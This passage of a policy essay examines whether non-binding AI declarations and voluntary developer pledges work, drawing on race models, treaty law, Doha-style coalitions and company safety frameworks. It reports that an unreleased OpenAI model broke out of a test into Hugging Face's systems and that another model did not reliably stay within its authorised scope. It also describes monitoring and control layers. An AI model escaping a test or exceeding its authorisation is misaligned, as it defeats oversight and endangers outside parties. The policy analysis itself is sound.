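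That comparison is between pairs of developers. A single developer has a further reason to be unsafe, since it can beat a safe rival to the whole prize. Suppose its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer then gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, sooner but at some risk. Safety is the better choice only if 3(1 − *r*)*s* is less than 1, which at the same speed requires *r* to be above about 78%. When *r* is between one third and 78%, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but both tend to end up unsafe.

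| Chance of disaster (*s* = 1.5) | Better for the two developers | Penalties for all unsafe work | Penalties only for broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | Can suppress useful fast work | Developers decline to promise and work fast |
| 33% to 78% | Both safe | Often fail if penalties are inefficient | Less unsafe work, even with weaker penalties |
| Above 78% | Both safe | Both safe | Both safe |

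In much of the middle range, the most successful developers promise to work safely, keep the promise if the rival has promised too, and punish a rival that breaks its promise. If the rival refuses to promise, they work unsafely as well. Refusing therefore gives the rival no head start, so the promise can work even though it is voluntary.

The model assumes a severe penalty. In its main examples, punishment cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer, and the rival always notices the cheating. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Han and his co-authors suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, but the effect of that would again depend on how many customers care.

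A bigger problem is that the model counts only the developers' earnings, so a disaster costs only the developer that caused it. Under the model, a race with a 30% chance of disaster should therefore be left alone, because the two companies earn more on average by taking the risk. If the model also counted harm to the public, the range in which unsafe work is worthwhile would shrink and might disappear. The case against blanket penalties is much weaker for disasters that harm the public.

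### The American case for self-policing

The Trump administration also relies on companies to restrain themselves. After six of them signed the White House accord in September 2026, Trump told reporters that they "understand that they have to self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. He called the accord "morally binding". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial argument that "safety is how trust is earned". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed but called the accord only "a start".

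*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the administration's reasons. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that policy focused on speculative risks hampers competition, entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he believes the world abandoned out of fear, and warned that governments could use centralised control, imposed in the name of safety, for tyranny. But he said that public trust in AI requires policy frameworks, some of them regulatory, and he prefers rules for particular sectors and uses.

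His other objection is to international bodies. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that each country's legislators should regulate for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The day before, Trump had described AI as a race with China that the United States must win, which makes any delay look dangerous. In February, when the General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". According to AP, she argued that international bodies may fall under the influence of authoritarian governments that want surveillance societies, and that the UN had not chosen the panel openly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, replied that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent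 review.

Some of this is persuasive. Many governments that vote in the Assembly have no frontier developer to supervise, and some would welcome better tools for surveillance. But most of these objections apply to a global regulator, and a declaration has none of a regulator's powers. It is unlikely to entrench large companies, because small ones are free to ignore it. Kratsios's warning that international dialogue must not lead to global governance is the American objection that does apply to declarations, but it matters only if non-binding texts have effects. The administration also issues such texts when it agrees with them. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity, and IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him urging governments not to approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

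Marchant defends soft law, but he writes that the tech giants' recent behaviour makes it difficult to say that anyone should trust them to regulate themselves. He also thinks that companies often follow voluntary guidelines to prevent binding rules. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video-game publishers, who created their own rating system to avoid government interference. The accord maintains some threat of binding rules by mentioning possible future laws, but Trump's promises not to "stifle" the technology weaken that threat.

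### When the prize is large

Marchant concedes that AI is a hard case because some guidelines ask companies to give up profit, for instance by not deploying ways to manipulate people. Critics go further and argue that outside pressure is weakest where the most money is at stake.

In the model of press coverage, a larger prize doesn't by itself weaken the pressure, because a larger *b* also gives customers more to withhold. The pressure fails when the cost of safety grows faster than the amount customers can withhold. This could happen close to a breakthrough, if a month's delay might lose the whole market. The pressure could also fail if one model is so much better than the rest that customers stay despite a scandal, which lowers *x*. If several companies sell models of similar quality, customers can leave easily and reputation should matter more. *Social physics in the age of artificial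 intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models mostly assume that one winner takes everything, though advanced AI may support several products side by side. It treats the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open research question.

The little experimental evidence there is favours the case for non-binding norms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players in the 90% group still often chose the unsafe option, about as often as those in the 60% group. Raising the expected loss may therefore deter a racing company less than the size of that loss would suggest. A rival's safe choice made players more likely to switch to safety, so a text that lets developers see one another's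 restraint might achieve more than a larger penalty, although the finding about rivals comes from an exploratory analysis.

Reputation has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Customers punish products that harm them, but they have little reason to leave one that harms only other people. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, language models playing the users always adopted the AI, because adoption always benefited them in that setup. A real system could serve its users well while making it easier for someone to attack a hospital's computers. The hospital's patients may not be the developer's customers, in which case they have no business to take elsewhere.

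## The case that declarations work by changing binding rules

On the third view, declarations matter because they can change the treaties, statutes and court rulings that govern a company, though they seldom change its behavior directly. This route is also open to people who aren't customers. Hospital patients who never bought a developer's product can't punish it by leaving, but they can vote, and a government can pass a law.

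A binding rule penalizes violations and also covers a developer's rivals, while an unenforced promise in the two-developer game does neither. People who hold this view can accept everything the race models imply about unenforced promises, because they claim only that declarations help governments change the payoffs.

### Five routes to binding effect

Governments that are parties to a treaty can settle what one of its provisions means by later adopting a statement about it. If a dispute over the provision reaches a court, the judges read the treaty in light of that statement. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used decisions from UN climate conferences in this way to identify 1.5°C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement.

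A treaty or statute can also give legal effect to a non-binding standard by requiring courts to presume that anyone who follows it has complied with the law. The WTO's agreement on food safety does this with the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which are not binding by themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes opt-in AI codes in its survey only if following them creates a formal presumption of compliance with a law already in force. This excludes codes that only anticipate future legislation.

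Sometimes a resolution condemns a practice, and a country with a large market then passes a law banning imports from countries that continue it. After the General Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets, the United States passed a law in 1992 that threatened import bans on countries whose vessels kept using them. The penalty came entirely from American law, but the resolution had set an agreed standard, which made it harder to dismiss the threat as protection for American fishing fleets.

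Legislators and treaty negotiators also copy from non-binding declarations. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that the EU AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding recommendation. That definition now helps to decide which companies have duties under the Act. Definitions are easier to copy than duties because every regulator needs a definition, but legislators and negotiators copy duties too. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that polluters should in principle bear the cost of pollution. According to the United Nations' published text of the climate opinion, states followed this recommendation in some treaties and national laws, mostly by making private companies strictly liable for particular hazardous activities, which means that the companies must pay even if they were careful.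 A similar law for AI accidents would raise *L*, the share of the harm that falls on the developer.

Finally, courts can use a non-binding text to decide how much care was reasonable, as Marchant suggested for injury lawsuits. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of the reporting framework under the G7's Hiroshima Process, in which companies publish how they follow a code of conduct for advanced AI. A court may find evidence in a company's report that the company took care, or that it knew of a danger and did less than it had promised. A company that fears the second outcome has a reason to publish less, which would weaken the outside scrutiny that reputation depends on.

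### How Article 31(3) works

The rules for reading treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, a court starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) then requires it to take three further things into account:

- (a) any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty;
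- (b) any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes such an agreement;
- (c) any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

A non-binding text can qualify under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention because the parties can agree on a treaty's meaning without making a new treaty. According to the General Assembly resolution published with the International Law Commission's conclusions on the subject, the rules in Article 31 are also customary law, so they apply to states that never joined the Convention.

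The Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision by a conference of a treaty's parties can qualify if it expresses "agreement in substance" about interpretation, even if the parties adopted it by consensus without a vote. The parties must also be aware of the interpretation and accept it, according to a Commission commentary published by the United Nations. That rules out most General Assembly resolutions, because a majority can pass a resolution over a treaty party's objection, without that party accepting the interpretation.

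The climate opinion shows how far this can go. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Court treated the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021 and the outcome of a 2023 review of progress as later agreements under Article 31(3)(a). It concluded that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary goal and used that figure to judge what the treaty's other obligations require. The opinion is advisory, so it did not decide a case against any state, but lawyers will cite it in cases that lead to binding rulings.

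The Court also declined to treat a widely endorsed soft-law principle as binding without a basis in the climate treaties. The Rio Declaration contains both the precautionary principle and the polluter-pays principle. The Court accepted precaution, which is also in the UN climate convention, as a guide to interpreting states' obligations. It held that the polluter-pays principle, which is not in the climate treaties, was not part of the law it had to apply.

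Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), a blog post by two international lawyers, objects to what the Court did accept. The line between interpreting a treaty and amending it is unclear, particularly when judges turn a promise to pursue efforts into a primary goal. The Court didn't explain what counts as agreement in substance. States often let a consensus decision pass without supporting all of it, so they might become bound by things they never accepted. One scholar the post cites counts more than 900 decisions under the climate treaties that might now have legal weight.

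Negotiators will probably respond by arguing harder over every word, and the Columbia Law School post half-jokingly suggests a clause in which the parties deny any agreement in substance. This makes the whole strategy harder, because if governments expect courts to turn declarations into law, those that don't want the law will insist on vaguer declarations.

### How Global South countries shape the rules

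Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that governments without a frontier developer can have more influence over AI than it might seem. They are researchers at the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa, and they reason mainly by analogy from how coalitions of developing countries have shaped other international rules.

Some of their examples concern the design of institutions. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, insisted that the UN's trade and development conference make decisions by consensus, so that every country would have an equal stake in them, whatever its size or wealth. Developing countries also helped write into the UN climate convention the principle that all states share responsibility but richer ones bear more of it. Other examples concern how countries use existing rules. South Africa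 dismantled its nuclear weapons and then became an influential advocate of disarmament.

According to Abungu and colleagues, these countries have most influence when they unite behind a narrative, meaning a strategic account of who is responsible for a problem and what should follow. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, the narrative was that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would hold back poor countries' growth. India, then the third-largest emitter of carbon, argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and had the most room to cut. Under the final agreement, developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide targets, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards them.

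The main example is the conflict between public health and drug patents. TRIPS required WTO members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As HIV/AIDS spread, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health mattered more than patent rights. The African Group at the WTO used that argument to request a special meeting on access to medicines. In November 2001, in Doha, WTO members adopted a declaration confirming that governments could decide for themselves when to grant a compulsory licence, and in 2003 they made it easier for countries without drug factories to import cheap copies. The public health narrative united a coalition that put the issue on the agenda, and the resulting declaration changed how governments could use a binding rule.

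For AI, Abungu and colleagues mostly warn that if Global South governments come to believe that highly capable AI is crucial to their development, they may support weaker international rules to get the technology sooner. These governments may also relax their own data-protection and labour laws to attract developers. Abungu and colleagues saw signs of this by 2023. One report urged African countries to adopt AI because even a fraction of its projected effect on growth in the United States and China would transform African economies. They recommend training Global South officials on the risks of AI as well as the benefits, and including their countries in negotiations from the start, since a government that has to fight for a seat will distrust the result.

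The cases support the claim that such coalitions can influence binding rules, but they don't show how often this happens. Abungu and colleagues say there is "no doubt" that pressure from India and its allies made a big difference in Paris, but they don't compare it with campaigns that failed. In 1974 developing countries secured a General Assembly declaration on a New International Economic Order, which called for the regulation of multinational companies, among other things. Rich countries largely ignored it. That campaign also had a popular narrative and a large coalition, but it had no binding rule that its members could reinterpret.

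### What has to be in place

It is hard to say which binding rule a declaration on AI would interpret. The obvious candidate is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that 18 countries and the European Union had signed it but that it was still not binding in March 2026. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It also lets governments choose how to cover private companies. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles general, which would leave plenty for a later statement by the parties to settle, but only if the states where frontier developers are based had ratified it.

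Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, object that neither this convention nor the EU AI Act deals with the risk of AI causing human extinction. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, so the right to life in human rights treaties already obliges states to regulate AI even while scientists disagree about the danger. If they are right, a declaration could spell out what this existing duty requires without waiting for a new treaty. The Court's climate opinion gives them only partial support, because the Court used precaution to interpret other rules and not as a source of duties by itself.

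A coalition also needs votes in a body that can do more than recommend. The WTO decides by consensus, so a bloc that stays together can hold up whatever the others want. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, an article in the Journal of International Economic Law, credits the outcome to developing countries' coalition, which held together throughout the talks and kept the United States and the European Union from outmanoeuvring them. Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, but there they can only recommend. A coalition on AI might also be harder to hold together. Countries that wanted cheaper medicines had little reason to disagree with one another, whereas some governments fear AI and others mainly want access to it.

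A declaration still needs some government to act on it. One that permits compulsory licences doesn't help patients until a health ministry issues a licence, and the driftnet resolution would have been weaker without an American import law. The United States could restrain more frontier developers than any other government, but the Trump administration opposes international rules on AI. Abungu and colleagues suggest that other countries could act at home, for example by requiring risk assessments from developers who adapt the most advanced open models. They concede that this needs well-resourced agencies, which most Global South countries lack, but they think India and Singapore have shown through tax enforcement that they can build such agencies when a goal matters enough. A company may still be able to avoid one country's rules by doing the work in another.

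### Where the comparison with patents may fail

A patent exists because a government grants and enforces it. At Doha, governments agreed that they could do less for patent holders. Slowing down an AI developer requires a government to take new action, because a company doesn't need the state to grant it a special right to train a model.

A country that licenses a cheap copy of a medicine also gains at once, whatever its neighbours do, whereas a country that makes its AI developers wait puts them at a disadvantage while developers elsewhere catch up. Competition between companies then becomes competition between governments. The climate opinion shows that a later text can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, but the treaty already mentioned 1.5°C and its parties had repeatedly endorsed the figure.

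The harm was also easier to see. By 2001 AIDS was killing large numbers of people who could not afford the patented drugs that could treat them. The worst harms that people fear from AI haven't happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Precaution is meant for such cases, but it is harder to build a coalition around precaution than around deaths that have already occurred.

Changing binding rules through a declaration can also be slow. WTO members adopted the Doha declaration in 2001, six years after TRIPS took effect, and agreed to write its import arrangement permanently into the treaty only in December 2005. Developers release several generations of models in that time. A declaration adopted now might therefore shape the rules for systems that don't exist yet but do nothing about the ones companies are about to release.

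The comparison works better where a binding rule hinders a government that already wants to act. For example, a regulator might want to inspect a developer's model but fear that a trade agreement protects it as a trade secret. A declaration confirming the regulator's right to inspect would then serve much the same purpose as the Doha declaration.

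## Whether AI developers have kept the promises they signed

Until a government writes a declaration's recommendations into law, the main check on frontier developers is their own promises. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for overseeing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the EU AI Act, and judged developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost included these commitments because they govern the most capable systems in practice.

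People who think competition overrides unenforced norms would expect companies to keep the parts of these promises that cost little, and to drop or reword the rest when they become expensive. Those who think norms can influence companies without enforcement would expect at least one developer to have given up money to keep its word when no accident, regulator or customer forced it to.

### The White House commitments of 2023

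In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangers (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made sound and pictures, publish what their models can and can't do, and support research on harms to society and on problems such as climate change. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

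The White House commitments at first applied only to models more powerful than any on the market. A company catching up with a rival could therefore release a model that the commitments didn't cover, even though players who had fallen behind were the most likely to choose the unsafe option in an idealised race experiment. When a second group of companies signed, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

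Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken from the White House text, and gave a company a point if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the item describes. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks, so a company's score depended on what it chose to disclose. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence and score zero on them.

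The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group. Even OpenAI missed five items, including a programme to detect insider threats and reports on its model's limitations. Companies did much better on some items than on others:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
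|---|---|
| Reports on what its models can do | 16 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports on uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-teaming for every risk the White House listed | 2 |
| Safety teams with real resources or authority | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
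| Help for citizens in understanding AI | 0 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards companies for describing what their models can do. The forum point also took almost no effort, since all 16 companies earned it by joining the same government consortium. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them full marks for labelling such output. Each of these companies got five of its 30 points, or 17%, for joining the consortium and making no audio or image models.

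The security of model weights scored lowest of the eight commitments, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two items out of three. The low score is only weak evidence against the idea, drawn from the chemical industry, that developers would readily honour a pledge against theft, because a company with good security has reason not to describe it and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. Meta, which scored zero, was giving away the weights of its main models in 2024.

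The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, the second-lowest of the scores that Wang and colleagues discuss. Secrecy explains this score less well, because a company has to advertise such rewards or nobody will claim them. Half of the signatories scored zero, so this looks more like a promise that companies didn't keep.

The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The individual scores support this explanation. The six highest scorers all signed in July and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers. The other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Being a large frontier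 developer therefore seems to have mattered more than signing early. The Forum also publishes technical guidance meant partly to help its members meet such commitments, so membership itself may have raised their scores.

The study cannot show what the pledge changed, because the researchers scored each company only once, after it had signed, and scored no companies that hadn't signed. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies before and after joining, and members with non-members. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report publicly six months after making a promise, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise. They also recommend more exact wording, and their own scoring shows the need for it. The White House text only committed companies to "protecting children", so the researchers credited any constructive step. Meta received the point for its work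 with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. Four more companies signed later.

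Most of the leading developers had already published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google four days before the summit opened. OpenAI's (2025) account of its progress on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments begins with its own framework, which is five months older than the Seoul text.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are better evidence that the promise had an effect, because they had not yet acted. All three published their frameworks in the two weeks before the Paris summit, which is hard to explain except by the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft at the time of the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took until August. Several smaller signatories, including the French company Mistral, published nothing in time. A fixed date and a simple task got some large companies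 to act, although writing a policy costs far less than delaying a model.

Publication also let companies borrow from one another. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and that its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Meta and Anthropic shared their methods voluntarily, and a shared format makes it easier for outsiders to see which developer has promised less.

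*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists what the developers' policies have in common. The policies include schedules for testing, provisions for oversight, and conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the company can contain it. They also include procedures for changing the policy, which a company can use to change the conditions for halting.

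Signatories had also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise, and Google answered that it was meeting its commitments. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the Seoul text set no deadline for developers to report on a model.

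The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, gave no developer an overall grade above C+ in either of its 2025 AI Safety Index reports. In both reports, no developer got better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The institute grades companies against its own standard of adequate safety, so a poor grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise.

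### When rivals don't wait

A promise to stop development costs a company much more to keep than a promise to publish. In its original framework, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That is the same reasoning as in the two-developer game. Competition is the most likely reason for the change, since the decision to pause now depends on how far ahead Anthropic is.

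The new rule can be defended on the grounds that a pause that hands the lead to a less careful company could leave the public worse off, and that a promise a company can realistically keep is more believable than one it can't. But Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is, and the promise now lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Still, because Anthropic had published the old pledge, outsiders could see the company withdraw it and ask why.

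OpenAI prepared for the same problem. Its 2025 framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so the safeguards must be in place during development.

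If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may then make the change only if three conditions hold:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

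The same provision was still in OpenAI's online announcement of the framework in June 2026.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected rival model, OpenAI's refusal to give the same help loses it customers and protects few people. But if OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 3, OpenAI may lower its own to just above 3, provided it judges that the overall risk hardly changes. Any other company with a similar clause may do the same. Each must stay above the rival it cites, so safeguards wouldn't keep falling indefinitely, but the least careful developer would end up setting the level for all of them.

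OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. A group of its senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. One critic, who thought the 2025 version better organised than the old one, wrote in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards mostly leave open how sure the company must be that they work. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the EU AI Act and similar laws. It uses the voluntary framework partly for practices that go further than the law requires, and it is free to weaken those practices.

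### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke out of a test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safety framework ties a company's duties to how capable it thinks a model is, so an underestimate can mean that those duties don't apply, even if no one decided to break a promise.

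On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused the training that prepares models for release for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold and begun rewriting its framework. It also introduced a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every fragment of text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI made the system mandatory for an important stage of training in all its most capable models. The system adds about 20% to the computing a model needs, so a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks on the same machines. Unlike the two-week pause, the monitoring is an expense that recurs in every run it covers. It is also hard to dismiss as a gesture, since few customers would notice if OpenAI quietly switched it off.

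The framework also played a part, because it required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, was at that level, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and set out the safeguards it required. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

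It is debatable whether the rule restrained OpenAI. The company wrote it sixteen months before it was needed, and some of the work did stop. But the halt had to last only until OpenAI specified a standard, and nobody else had a say in that standard. Twenty-five days passed between the public warning about Astra and the designation. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite only after it suspected that Astra had reached that level.

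OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents, suspending training and testing of its most capable models to concentrate on safety despite losing ground to its competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

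Of all these decisions, the shelved release comes closest to a developer giving up revenue to follow its own rule, but two things weaken it as evidence. First, OpenAI says its stricter requirements date from the July incident, so the rule that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra may not have existed in the same form before then. Second, OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that exceeds its instructions can harm paying customers, who can sue or leave, while a stranger whose systems it attacks can only sue.

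Legal pressure was also growing. Crowell & Moring's law firm analysis *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that by October, private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees were investigating alleged harms from AI with increasing aggressiveness. That raises *L*, the part of the harm that falls on the developer. An incident that made the danger visible and lawsuits that made it expensive could together explain most of what OpenAI did. If so, its framework mattered mainly because it gave managers a threshold and a procedure when they needed them in a crisis, not because it caused the decision.

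Anthropic weakened its promise in February, while the harm it guarded against was still hypothetical. OpenAI's pauses, its most expensive precautions, came after its own model had attacked another company. This difference in timing may explain why the companies responded in opposite ways. If the pattern is general, pledges have the least effect before anything has gone wrong, which is when they are most needed. Two companies are too few to establish that.

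OpenAI has since called on the other leading developers to adopt common limits. According to RBC-Ukraine, the proposal would require a developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold of capability, partly to avoid putting cautious companies at a commercial disadvantage. The first test would be whether people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggests placing models on a scale using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests.

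The proposal fits the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe at intermediate levels of risk, where a common standard can help a company even if no court enforces it. But a company that has just lost ground also gains if its rivals slow down, so the proposal alone does not show restraint. It does suggest that OpenAI thinks it would lose a lot by continuing to pause alone.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

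The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 contains no thresholds of that kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training or deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and prevent it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
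2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Business Standard, the accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. It has no deadline or penalty, and Crowell & Moring notes that it mentions turning the measures into law only as something that may make sense "over time".

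Rost uses a definition of accountability that requires an outsider to be able to see what the overseen party does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. The accord lets an auditor see a company's controls and lets a committee ask questions, but the committee belongs to the company, and no outsider can impose consequences. The accord's audits could have the same weakness as the chemical industry's. An auditor would check whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do until the signatories agree on standards.

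Five of the six signatories, all but xAI, had also signed the White House commitments of 2023, and they scored between 50% and 83% in the study by Wang and colleagues. Both texts cover testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The accord improves on the earlier text in one respect, since the White House arranged no monitoring in 2023 but called the companies back after nine weeks in 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that came out of the meeting on 3 December, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended.

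| Date | What the companies are due to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

Some of these milestones are worded more firmly than others. The companies "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to hold the committee meeting. Outsiders will at least be able to tell when a company misses a date, as they could with the Seoul deadline. None of the milestones requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and the penalty for missing one is still embarrassment and perhaps impatience from the White House.

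The most concrete step a signatory has taken since September came from a promise that predates the accord. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its first placements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and will examine whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. The rules cover a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings, but none of their headings concerns a power to delay a release.

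OpenAI did this within about nine weeks of Altman's pledge, though it faced no penalty for failing to. A rival's public promise seems to have been the immediate cause, which supports the view that norms can spread among competitors without a court to enforce them. OpenAI had also just been through a damaging incident, and outside assessors help to repair a reputation. Letting them in takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it doesn't require the company to lose any sales.

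A promise to slow down together would cost much more, and it is risky under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The firm adds that the signatories' regular meetings on standards may raise the same concern. This legal risk makes it harder for any text to lower *C*, the cost of delay. Companies may therefore find it safer to agree on auditors and committees than on speed, regardless of what they think would reduce the danger.

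### The record that would settle the question

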